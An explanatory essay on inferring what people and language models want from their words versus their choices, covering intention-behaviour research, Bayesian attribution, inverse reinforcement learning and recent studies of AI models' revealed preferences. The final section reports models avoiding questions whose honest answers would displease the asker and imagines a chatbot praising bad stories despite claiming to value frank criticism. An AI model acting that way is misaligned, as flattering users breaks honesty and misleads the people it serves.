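If an attitude's correlation with a single act is ρ = 0.15, and the correlation between any two acts is *r* = 0.05, then the attitude's correlation with the total is 0.39 for ten acts and 0.61 for a hundred. Rain or a headache may prevent one act without affecting the next, so such accidents tend to cancel out over many acts, while the attitude pushes every act in the same direction.

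Obstacles don't cancel out over many occasions if the same one comes back every time. People who miss one Tuesday class usually miss the next, so the correlation between any two Tuesdays (*r*) might be 0.9. Forty Tuesdays then give a correlation of 0.16 between what people say they want and what they do, hardly better than the 0.15 from one. Fishbein and Ajzen's participants had a hundred different ways to be religious, whereas Ana's interpreter has watched her decline the same way of learning Portuguese forty times.

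Asking a narrower question can also improve the prediction. Ajzen and colleagues recommend asking about the same action, object, place and time as the act being predicted. Across eight experiments that compared the two approaches directly, people's attitude to the specific act had an average correlation of 0.54 with doing it, against 0.13 for their general attitude to its object. The answer to "Do you want to go to the class on Tuesday?" is a better guide to who will attend than the answer to "Do you want to learn Portuguese?", and the answer to "Are you going?" is better still.

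### The gap between intention and behaviour

Intentions predict behaviour better than almost anything else psychologists have measured. In 2002, Paschal Sheeran combined ten earlier reviews covering 422 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53 between intending to do something and later doing it. This means intention accounts for only 28% of the variation in what people do.

Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, estimate that overall people act on their intentions about half the time. When intentions and actions don't match, it is nearly always because people intended to do something and didn't. Between 26% and 57% of people who intend to use condoms, go for cancer screening or exercise fail to do so, while people who don't intend to do these things rarely do them.

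Researchers have the most data on exercise. Across 25 samples with nearly 30,000 people, about 39% intended to exercise and did, 33% intended to and didn't, 26% neither intended to nor did, and 4% did more than they had intended. Inferring that the people who didn't exercise hadn't intended to would therefore have been wrong more than half the time.

Correlations may still overstate the effect of intentions, because people who already exercise also tend to say that they intend to. Thomas Webb and Sheeran therefore reviewed 47 experiments in 2006 that had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations, and behaviour changed by 0.36 as a result. McDermott (2016) compares this with a later analysis of exercise alone, where a change of 0.45 in intention went with a change of only 0.15 in behaviour. People also describe their own behaviour too favourably.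 Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, report that intention and a sense of control together explained 26% of the variation in how much exercise people said they took, but 12% when researchers measured it objectively.

People sometimes fail to act on an intention because they forget it. In one experiment, 8% of young, healthy people forgot to do what they had intended after a delay of five seconds, and 24% forgot if they had something else to attend to. People's intentions also change. In another study, students said twice, five weeks apart, how much they intended to study over the winter holiday. The correlation between intention and actual studying was 0.58 for students whose answers stayed similar and 0.08 for those whose answers changed. If Ana has lost her Sunday resolve by Monday night, she no longer has that intention to act on when Tuesday comes.

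Sheeran and Webb describe experiments in which people intended to do something because of the kind of person they wanted to be. They were less likely to do it when somebody else took notice of the intention, apparently because they already felt like that kind of person. If Ana's colleagues treat her as someone who is learning Portuguese, her lunchtime remarks may be sincere and still make her less likely to go.

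The remedy with the best evidence is a specific plan, such as "if it is six o'clock on Tuesday, I will walk straight to the bus stop". In 94 studies, plans like this improved people's success by an average of 0.65 standard deviations compared with intention alone. An interpreter can use such a plan as a test. If Ana makes one and starts going, she probably wanted to go all along and had been forgetting or dithering. If nothing changes, the interpreter can rule out those simple explanations.

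### Members who don't go to the gym

People who keep failing may also be wrong about themselves. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Some had chosen a flat fee of more than $70 a month, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. The flat fee saves money only for someone who goes more than seven times a month. These members went 4.3 times on average, at more than $17 a visit, and each paid about $600 more over the course of their membership than they would have with passes.

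The gym members probably expected to go more often than they did. An interpreter who looked only at their choices would have to say that they liked paying more for the same visits, which is far less plausible. They could also have chosen the flat fee to motivate themselves, since each visit is free once the month is paid for. But that doesn't explain why members with monthly contracts paid extra for the right to cancel at any time, yet were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than members who had committed to a year at the start. Someone who knew her own habits wouldn't pay for the right to cancel and then fail to use it. DellaVigna and Malmendier conclude that the leading explanation is overconfidence about future self-control or future efficiency.

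Ana may be making a similar mistake. "I'll start going next week" is harder to correct than a false belief about enrolment, because each failure has its own excuse and next week hasn't happened yet. But the gym members did go about once a week, so there is little reason to doubt that they wanted some exercise, and they were wrong only about how much they would do. Ana would have to be wrong about whether she will go at all.

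### Savers who lock up their own money

Economists often explain such behaviour by present bias, meaning that people give extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose an evening in class is worth 10 to Ana in later benefits and costs her 6 in effort on the night, and that she counts anything in the future at half its value. On Sunday both the effort and the benefits lie ahead:

½ × (10 − 6) = 2

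so she plans to go. On Tuesday the effort is immediate:

½ × 10 − 6 = −1

and she stays at home. The same thing happens every week, without any change in what she values. If she doesn't know this about herself, she will behave like the gym members and pay for a whole term in advance. If she does know, she will look for a way to tie her own hands.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, found that some people choose to restrict access to their own savings. Working with a bank in the Philippines, they surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, and a month later offered 710 of them, chosen at random, a new savings account. Its only special feature was that clients couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a date or a total they had chosen themselves. A person who never struggled to save would have no use for this restriction, and it would keep her from her own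 money in an emergency. Yet 202 people (28.4%) opened an account.

The survey had included questions about choosing between money sooner and money later. Women whose answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to open the locked account. The account could also be a way to keep money from relatives who ask for it, but this pattern is what one would expect if the women were protecting their savings from themselves. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Count on Commitment* reports that the accounts increased savings, although only one in nine people made regular deposits.

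For these clients, a record of failing to save was compatible with wanting to save, and what they gave up is evidence that they wanted to. It is harder to tell what the other 72% wanted. They may not have wanted to save more, may have had no trouble saving, or may not have realized that they would have trouble. An interpreter who offers to hold Ana's €100 can therefore learn much more from her accepting than from her refusing.

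### Written instructions against choices

Gym members and savers could state the plans they acted against, but sometimes people can't state what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 American adults to choose between two lotteries 13 times, and then to write instructions for an AI model that would make similar choices for them. The participants later made 13 new choices. The researchers had the model, Claude Opus 4.5, predict the new choices from the earlier choices alone and from the instructions alone.

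The model was right 65% of the time with neither the choices nor the instructions, 71% with the instructions, and 74% with the choices. The instructions therefore provided about two thirds of the improvement that the choices did. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the less obvious pairs of lotteries.

Participants struggled mainly with putting their preferences into words. When the model wrote the instructions itself after seeing a person's 13 choices, it predicted correctly 73% of the time. People also couldn't tell which method was more accurate for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance.

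The experiment favoured choices as predictors, since the task was to predict similar choices, and nobody had to resist temptation. Ellis and Huang point out that if someone is biased towards the present, or wants to look good, it may be unclear which of her preferences is the true one. Still, the experiment lends some support to Dennett's suspicion that a declared desire may be a clumsy report of a different desire, and a couple of well-chosen offers might reveal what Ana actually wants.

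### What to expect from someone who does want it

As a starting point, an interpreter should expect a person who says she intends to do a specific thing that takes some effort to fail about half the time. Some people who tell a researcher that they intend to exercise are just being agreeable, so the failure rate among those who truly intend it is probably lower. Ana's failure rate should be higher, because she has mostly expressed a desire rather than an intention, and people want many things they never decide to do. A single missed class is therefore almost no evidence against her stated desire.

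Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2026) stress in *Beyond the cross-section* that the published rates describe groups. Half of all intenders would fail if each of them missed every other week, but also if half of them always went and the other half never did. Multiplying one half by itself forty times therefore doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often someone would miss forty weeks in a row. That would happen in about one in a trillion cases if every intender had an even chance each week, independent of earlier weeks, but in half of cases if half the intenders never went.

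The truth must lie somewhere in between. In one study that Jekauc and colleagues cite, about half the variation in people's intentions to exercise, and over three quarters of the variation in what they did each day, came from changes within the same person over time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fifth of the people who want to learn have some lasting obstacle and never go, while the rest miss half their classes. The probability that someone who wants to learn misses the first *n* classes is then

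0.2 + 0.8 × (1/2)ⁿ

which is 60% for one class, 22.5% for five, and almost exactly 20% for forty. On these figures the first five absences count for something against the desire, and the next thirty-five add almost nothing. How far the interpreter should then revise his view also depends on how likely he thought the desire was to begin with.

Failures to act are stronger evidence against a stated desire when they are of different kinds, because one obstacle is less likely to explain them all. A dread of sitting at a desk would explain every Tuesday session she missed, but not the app she never opened, the lesson she turned down in a friend's kitchen, the Brazilian film she didn't watch or the phrasebook she gave away. If someone wants to learn a language and has an even chance of taking each of five unrelated opportunities, she will miss all five only about 3% of the time.

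## Deciding which attribution to revise

A 3% chance is not by itself a reason for an interpreter to stop thinking that Ana wants to learn. He also has to ask how likely the five refusals would be under other explanations. If every other explanation makes them even less likely, the desire remains the best explanation he has. So he has to compare rival explanations, which he can do with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence.

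### Nine Tuesdays

Suppose the interpreter has narrowed the possibilities to three:

- Weak will: Ana wants to learn but often gives in to the sofa, so she goes to half the classes.
- Little desire: she hardly wants to learn, and goes one week in ten for the company.
- False belief: she wants to learn but wrongly thinks the class is full, and goes one week in ten in case somebody has dropped out.

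One half is roughly how often people act on their intentions in general. The interpreter thinks most people mean what they say about such things, so he starts by giving weak will a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation *h* after an absence is

P(*h* | absence) = P(absence | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(absence)

For weak will, the product on the right is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. For little desire and for false belief, it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The three products add up to 0.58, the overall probability of an absence, so the probability of weak will falls from 0.8 to 0.40/0.58, or about 0.69. Each further absence multiplies the product for weak will by 0.5 and the other two by 0.9. After six absences, the interpreter tells Ana that the class has places. If false belief was the right explanation, she should now go half the time.

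| | Weak will | Little desire | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After one absence | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| After six absences | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| After three more, if he says nothing | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| After three more, if he tells her there are places | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

Weak will fades quickly, because if it were right she would probably have turned up by now. Little desire and false belief stay exactly level. Each gives an absence a probability of 0.9, so an absence multiplies the odds between them by 0.9/0.9 = 1, and four hundred absences would do no more than six. The interpreter could watch Ana's front door for years without learning whether to revise the desire or the belief. Telling her about the places separates them within three weeks, because the news changes what she does only if she had the false belief. If she had gone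 on the first Tuesday after hearing it, false belief would have risen to about 0.70. (She has to believe the news, of course. If she thinks he is just being kind, her absences mean what they meant before.)

The calculation also shows how much it matters that Dennett and Stich disagree about what to revise first. Dennett's interpreter would give little desire a higher starting probability, and Stich's would favour weak will. If the starting odds are 8 to 1 for weak will over little desire, each absence multiplies them by 5/9, and after four absences they are below even. On these figures, an interpreter who starts at 8 to 1 needs only about four more absences to reach the same odds as one who starts at even.

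However, Bayes' rule only distributes probability among the explanations the interpreter has listed. If Ana has no settled attitude to Portuguese and the list omits that possibility, the interpreter can calculate correctly and still become confident in a false explanation.

### Absences with a common cause

The calculation counts each Tuesday as an independent test. But suppose Ana breaks her ankle and spends six weeks in plaster. If the interpreter knows about the ankle, he can't infer from her absences whether she wants to learn Portuguese, since she would have stayed at home either way.

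Suppose he doesn't know why she missed the first class, but thinks that whatever kept her away will probably last. He might then put the probability of each later absence at 0.95 if she is weak-willed and 0.98 if she hardly wants to learn. Six absences favour little desire over weak will by a factor of

(0.9/0.5) × (0.98/0.95)⁵ ≈ 2.1

A single absence favours little desire over weak will by a factor of 1.8, and six independent absences would favour it by 1.8⁶, or about 34. These six are not independent, so together they count for little more than one. If he uses the same figures for false belief as for little desire, weak will still has a probability of 0.66, compared with 0.11 before.

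Weakness of will can be a lasting cause too. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An observer who treats her lapses as random will see far too many for chance to explain, and conclude that she doesn't want to quit. He may predict her smoking very well and still be wrong about what she values. If tiredness and the sofa keep Ana from acting every week, an interpreter who models her weakness of will as random will make the same mistake about her.

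### Running a planner backwards

The probabilities in Ana's example are invented. To get better ones, the interpreter needs a theory of how people act on what they want, which he can then run in reverse. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people do something like this whenever they watch someone act. In their formula, where ∝ means "is proportional to",

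P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The first term on the right comes from a model of planning. The agent incurs a penalty for each step until it reaches its goal, so shorter routes are better. It usually takes the better step, but not always, and a single number sets how reliably it does so.

Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving around a room with a wall and three marked goals, A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and people judged where the dot was heading. When the wall was solid, a dot walking round it could equally well have been going to A or B. When the wall had a gap on the way to B, people who saw the dot walk round the wall soon thought B unlikely, because a dot heading for B would have used the gap. The model gave the same result. For the same reason, an absence is stronger evidence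 against Ana's stated desire if she has just turned down a lift than if she would have needed two buses.

The researchers compared several versions of the model. One gave the agent a single fixed goal, so a detour could only be treated as noise. Another allowed the goal to change, and it matched people's judgements best in that experiment. An interpreter who considers only whether Ana wants to learn or is erratic assumes a fixed goal, and will miss the possibility that she wanted to learn until March.

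All the versions assumed the agent sees its surroundings correctly, so none could represent someone who wrongly thinks a class is full. Baker and colleagues describe the problem as "ill-posed", meaning that actions alone don't determine the answer and the observer needs strong prior knowledge about what goals people have.

Computer scientists call a closely related method inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the machine learns behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and infers the reward function. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists independently developed nearly the same mathematics to study people's choices over time. The largest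 application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Researchers can apply the method to AI agents as well as to people.

### Doughnuts and a closed noodle shop

Evans and colleagues extended inverse planning to people with false beliefs and poor self-control. They modeled impulsiveness by dividing the value of an outcome *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where a larger *k* means less patience. If *k* = 1, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because 110/32 is more than 100/31. On day 30 she takes the $100, much as a present-biased Ana drops her Sunday plan on Tuesday.

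In one of their examples, a diner sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop, and goes in. No fixed preference explains this well, because a nearer branch of the same shop lay in the other direction. Her behavior makes sense if she prefers the café but didn't foresee the temptation. In another example, a diner reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, which suggests that she did foresee the temptation. But her route also passes a noodle shop that is closed. If she didn't know it was closed, she may have wanted noodles all along and settled for the café.

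The method works out the probability of every combination of preferences, beliefs and impulsiveness together. In one test, a diner ate doughnuts on two days out of three and went the long way round to the café on the other. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 people who saw the same three trips agreed. Anyone who simply counted choices would have said doughnuts, so many people don't judge that way, though with a margin of error of seven points the result doesn't show that most people would favour the café. The detour counted for a lot because it made little sense unless she was avoiding temptation. Similarly, if Ana took a notebook to a café near the school to avoid going home to her sofa, one such evening could outweigh several absences.

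In two other experiments, people explained a diner's doughnuts by temptation when they knew that she was familiar with the area and had already seen her go to the café twice. False beliefs and different preferences were more popular explanations when people knew neither. So people may have no fixed order of revision of the kind Dennett and Stich disagree about. They seem to turn to weakness of will once they have reason to rule out the other explanations.

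These experiments compare the model with human judgement, but they can't show whether either is correct, because the diners were drawings with no real preferences. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated people walking around a town, so they knew what each walker believed and wanted and could check attributions against this. Some walkers wrongly believed that certain places were closed. The researchers trained a neural network to detect these beliefs by comparing each walker's usual destinations with recent ones. If someone who often went to a café has stopped going, she may think it has shut.

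Even after training on the true answers, the network was poor at finding false beliefs. It scored about 33% on a measure that combines the share of false beliefs it found with the share of its reports that were correct. Ana's case would be harder still because she has never been to the class. If she had gone regularly and then stopped, that could suggest she now thinks it is full.

### A reversed Ana

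These methods all assume something about how people get from what they want to what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how much an observer could learn without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which records what she wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her good sense, biases and bad habits. Her policy π is what she would do in every possible situation, and a pair of planner and reward fits her if

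p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the policy π completely. In Ana's case, he knows what she would do if the class moved into her building, if her sister held €100 of her money, or if someone told her there were places. Even then, every reward function R fits, because he can pair it with a planner that produces π regardless of the reward. Ana might want more than anything to keep a lighthouse and still go home to the sofa, because her planner produces that behavior whatever she wants.

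That planner is a cheat, but a less obvious one causes more trouble. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose a sensible interpreter thinks Ana likes quiet evenings, would quite like to know Portuguese, and is fairly good at getting what she wants. On the reversed interpretation, she hates quiet evenings, would rather not know Portuguese, and is just as good at getting what she *doesn't* want. Both interpretations imply the same behaviour in every situation, so no experiment on Ana could distinguish them. Telling her about the places was informative only because the interpreter had already assumed she tends to pursue what she wants.

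The natural response is to choose the simplest interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward together. They describe three pairs that are nearly as short as any that fit:

- a person who wants nothing and follows π anyway;
- a person who wants, at every moment, to do exactly what she does, and does it;
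- a person who wants, at every moment, not to do what she does, and always fails.

On the revealed-preference view, Ana happily chooses forty evenings at home, much like the person who always wants to do what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic description of someone would take a longer program, because it must specify which habits are biases and how strong each one is. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic description would have to account for why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

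This part of their argument is weaker. They offer it as a conjecture, and if Ana's behaviour really does come from something like a planner and a reward, a realistic description could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. The same reasoning might also count against simplicity in physics, since one could "explain" the history of the universe by a single law that lists everything that happens. Physicists don't take this as a reason to distrust simplicity.

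The reversed interpretation doesn't depend on the conjecture, however. Turning a realistic description into its opposite takes only a couple of minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. Physicists needn't worry about a theory with two minus signs that cancel out, because it makes the same predictions as the theory without them. With Ana, the difference matters to anyone who wants to do her a favour, because they would pay for her Portuguese lessons under one interpretation and keep her away from them under the other.

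### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and the observer can't get them from the behaviour. They point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must already share some such assumptions. The principle of charity is one example. Anyone who assumes that people mostly pursue what they want can dismiss the reversed Ana at once.

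The interpreter can't choose between the two interpretations from Ana's words alone, because her words are part of π and the reversed interpretation also fits π. The interpreter must also assume that people's reports of their desires are usually true.

An observer could also look at how a person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who stays in against a confident opponent. She may want to win his money and have worked out from her cards that she probably will. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. If the observer could read the procedure behind her move, seeing whether it used the cards or the opponent's manner would suggest which explanation was right. But the observer would need to know which parts of the procedure represented the cards, and so would still be making an assumption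 about content.

Even an observer who knows exactly how the planner works can't fully recover the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the result for a standard model of slightly noisy choice. Pick any number Φ(*s*) for each situation *s*, and change the reward for taking action *a* to

r′(*s*, *a*) = r(*s*, *a*) + γ E[Φ(*s*′)] − Φ(*s*)

Here *s*′ is the next situation, E is the average over what it might be, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the person multiplies the value of anything one step later. When we add up her rewards over time, each Φ she gains on entering a situation cancels the Φ she loses on leaving it. Only the Φ of her starting point remains, and she can't change that, so the two reward functions lead to the same behaviour. If one interpreter says that Ana would feel a burst of joy on finishing the course, followed by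 a faint, permanent regret that exactly offsets it, and another says that she would feel neither, nothing she does could show who is right.

Further assumptions can remove this ambiguity too. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialised fiction, in which the researchers assumed that giving up the story was worth exactly zero and measured everything else against that. An interpreter could likewise assign zero to Ana's evenings at home, but he would then be assuming something he might have wanted to find out. Watching someone in several environments also helps, but only if the observer assumes the right planner, because a reversed Ana would be reversed in every environment.

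How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the interpreter wants to do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under the standard models it is harmless if he uses the inferred reward in the environment where he learned it, but not guaranteed to be harmless in a new one. He might predict perfectly what Ana does on Tuesdays and be wrong about what she would do in Lisbon. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to beliefs. Behaviour only partly reveals an agent's beliefs about how the world works, which limits how well anyone can predict what it will do when circumstances change.

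*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a finite number of imperfect demonstrators can be enough to rule out every badly wrong reward function. But the observer needs to know roughly how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. In Ana's case, the observer would need to know roughly how weak-willed she is before working out what she wants.

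Skalse and Abate find that small errors in such assumptions, such as a slightly wrong discount factor or a slightly wrong view of what actions lead to, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose an evening in class would take Ana 6 units of effort and benefit her a year later, and she stays at home. If she discounts the future by 1% a week, the benefit can be worth at most 6/0.99⁵², or about 10 units, to her. If she discounts it by 5% a week, the benefit could be worth as much as 86. So the same absence may mean that she cares only a little about Portuguese, or that she cares a great deal and is impatient.

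Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which a more accurate model of human behaviour reduced the error, so the interpreter has reason to find out how patient Ana is. If he can't, he can choose a test in which patience hardly matters. If he offers her a course that pays off in two weeks and she turns it down, the most it could be worth to her is 6.1 at the lower discount rate and 6.6 at the higher one.

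## Whether a language model's words or its choices show what it wants

An interpreter can pick a test that suits Ana because he already knows a lot about human beings. He knows, for example, that an evening out takes effort, that a warm flat is pleasant in winter, and that few people care as much about next year as about next week. He doesn't have comparable background knowledge about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A company trains such a model on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, then usually trains it further to produce answers that people rate highly. As far as anyone knows, the model doesn't get hungry, tired or cold.

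Training doesn't necessarily give a language model the missing drives. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe the two stages of training as learning to predict text and then learning "to tell people what they want to hear", but rewarding a result doesn't guarantee a desire for it. For example, evolution favoured people who had children, yet plenty of people want none.

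It is also hard to separate a chatbot's words from its deeds, because producing words is most of what it does. Suppose a chatbot says that it wants to give honest criticism when it reviews people's writing, then praises forty bad short stories. The praise is also text, though the interpreter can still compare what the chatbot says about its preferences with the rest of its output. But he can't rely on acting being harder than talking, since a frank review takes a chatbot no more computation than a flattering one of the same length. Some models can also search the web, run code or send emails, which has effects outside the conversation, but they still trigger these actions by producing text.

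If a model's stated preference doesn't match its choices, the statement may be false, the model may have no stable preference, or the experimenter's method may have created the mismatch.

### What a model would need in order to want something

Interpretationists can apply their view to language models with little change. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask whether beliefs, desires and intentions explain a model's behaviour well. Roughly, a good explanation is simpler than its rivals and predicts accurately across a wide range of circumstances, including some that never arise.

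Their main evidence is that models can invent names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person, and give true facts without revealing who it was. The model described "Marion Starlight", plainly Robespierre, who wrote a pamphlet in defence of the third estate, joined the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The easiest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre, which also predicts how it would answer further questions about Starlight. On the interpretationist view, the example is good evidence of an intention, but that intention need only last for one conversation, so the example doesn't show that the model wants anything from one conversation to the next.

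Goldstein and Levinstein look for inner representations of the world and stable dispositions to act, and they find strong evidence for the first. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A second program, called a probe, could then predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. To check that a model uses such information, researchers can alter the activity that seems to represent a square and see whether the model's next moves change to match.

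This supports attributing something like a belief about the board. A desire would need to represent how the board *should* be and push the model's moves in that direction. Goldstein and Levinstein think models' play in games suggests such goals, but they think it is still unclear whether models' outputs are stable enough for goals to best explain them.

The case may be easier for "language agents", programs that combine a language model with a written record of goals and plans. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that on several leading theories such agents have beliefs and desires, because their designers built the sentences in that record to do what beliefs and desires do in people. They allow that someone who ties desire to the inner workings of human minds may disagree. But if an agent's record contains "learn Portuguese" and the agent never acts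 on it, the sentence is no better evidence of a desire than a note on Ana's fridge.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever attribute desires to language models themselves. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports that Cappelen and Dever use a cluster account of desire with eight features. Several could apply to a model, such as acting to bring something about or having one's attention captured by information that bears on it. Others are hard to apply, including a tendency to want pleasure and to want whatever one needs to survive and reproduce. As with Ana, whether a model counts as wanting something depends on how many features are enough. One of the eight is a disposition to believe that the desired thing is good, and the obvious way to test a chatbot for that is to ask it, so the interpreter would again be relying on its words.

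Friedman and Duede want researchers to test attributions by watching behaviour across varied settings. They doubt that probes alone are enough. One reason is that the results depend on the researcher's labels. In the Othello work, classifying squares by colour gave very different results from classifying them by player. Another reason is that probes can't easily separate believing something from merely accepting it for some purpose. For example, a couple who hire a tent for their wedding may plan as if it will rain without believing that it will. To find out whether they believe it, one has to change the evidence or the stakes and see what they do.

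Friedman and Duede propose varying a language model's training or standing instructions, the wording of the request, the tools available, and the earlier conversation. They cite Geng and colleagues, who asked models about issues such as banning single-use plastics and then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. Both answers and choices shifted after the models had read or argued about the subject.

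On this approach, a good test is one that a model would almost certainly fail if the attribution were wrong. This is sound advice, and it explains why five different kinds of missed opportunity counted for more against Ana's stated desire than forty Tuesdays. But Friedman and Duede also think researchers can predict and control models while setting aside whether they have attitudes. Anyone asking whether a model wants anything still needs one of the theories above to decide what its pattern of behaviour shows.

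### Making models do what they choose

Many experiments on models' preferences use only imagined situations. For example, a researcher may tell a model that it controls a runaway trolley and ask whether it would divert the trolley. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* that the model's answer isn't a revealed preference. They gave 20 models from ten companies pairs of tasks. Each model had to name one task from each pair on the first line of its response and then start work on it.

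In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 80 temperatures or 160. Three of the tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically, writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors, joke expansions of acronyms). For the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

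In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora. The researchers created 20 more by letting models write whatever they liked and then composing questions that would prompt similar text. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all nine categories of real ones. Wang and colleagues report the strength of preferences in Elo points, the system used to rate chess players. If one option is *d* points above another, the probability that the model chooses it is

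1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically over 600 points, which corresponds to a 97% probability of choosing the favourite. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. That feature lowered a question's score by 310 points, so models would choose an otherwise similar question without it about 86% of the time. The chatbot that says it wants honest criticism may therefore avoid questions that call for it. However, Wang and colleagues didn't separately ask the models what they cared about, so their result doesn't show that any model's report was false.

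The requirement to carry out the chosen task comes from experimental economics, where people who will get what they choose have a reason to choose truthfully, because they lose out if they choose wrongly. But the interpreter is still trying to find out whether converting 160 temperatures is any burden to a model. Performing the task makes the choice less hypothetical, but it doesn't restore the difference in burden that made Ana's attendance informative. The best evidence that the model's choices reflect preferences is how regular they are across hundreds of cases.

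Some irregularities came from the format, because several models strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a particular position. This bias affected the finding that more capable models have more coherent preferences, with fewer cycles in which they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67, and −0.60 after the researchers excluded the six models with the strongest position bias. On a third set of choices, between tasks from different occupations, the same exclusion left a correlation of −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

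Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models, on the grounds that a model with circular preferences is incoherent whatever the cause. An interpreter has reason to disagree, because in models with a strong position bias the cycles may result from a fault in the measure. Similarly, if a diner always orders the first dish listed and the restaurant keeps rearranging the menu, her taste in food will seem wildly unstable, but only because the menu changed.

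The setting affected what the models did even when they had complete freedom. When asked to write about anything they liked, the 20 models produced 400 essays, and another model labelled 84% of them "contemplative". Memory and attention were the most common themes. When given free time with web search and a computer for running programs, the models differed much more. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw fractals and other mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. An interpreter who had only the essays would think that the models all like much the same things.

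Wang and colleagues suspect that nobody intended many of these preferences, since companies reward models for doing tedious work. But models also learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who dislike tedium. The researchers couldn't test this because they had no versions of the models from before the later stage of training. A preference picked up from human writing could still be a preference, just as Ana might have got her enthusiasm for Lisbon from a novel.

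### Letting a model decline to choose

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) directly measured the gap between 24 models' stated and revealed rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They derived the stated rankings by asking the models which of two values mattered more, and the revealed rankings by giving them 3,000 dilemmas in which each of two actions favoured different values. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is negative if one tends to reverse the other.

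The dilemmas describe imagined situations, so by Wang and colleagues' standard both rankings come from statements. Comparing them is more like asking Ana whether she wants to learn Portuguese, and then whether she would go out on a wet Tuesday to learn it, than like comparing what she says with how she spends her evenings.

When models had to pick one side every time, the correlation varied widely between models, and for Llama 3.1 405B it was about 0.2. Mahajan and colleagues then let models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlation rose to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B, and it rose for most other models too. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

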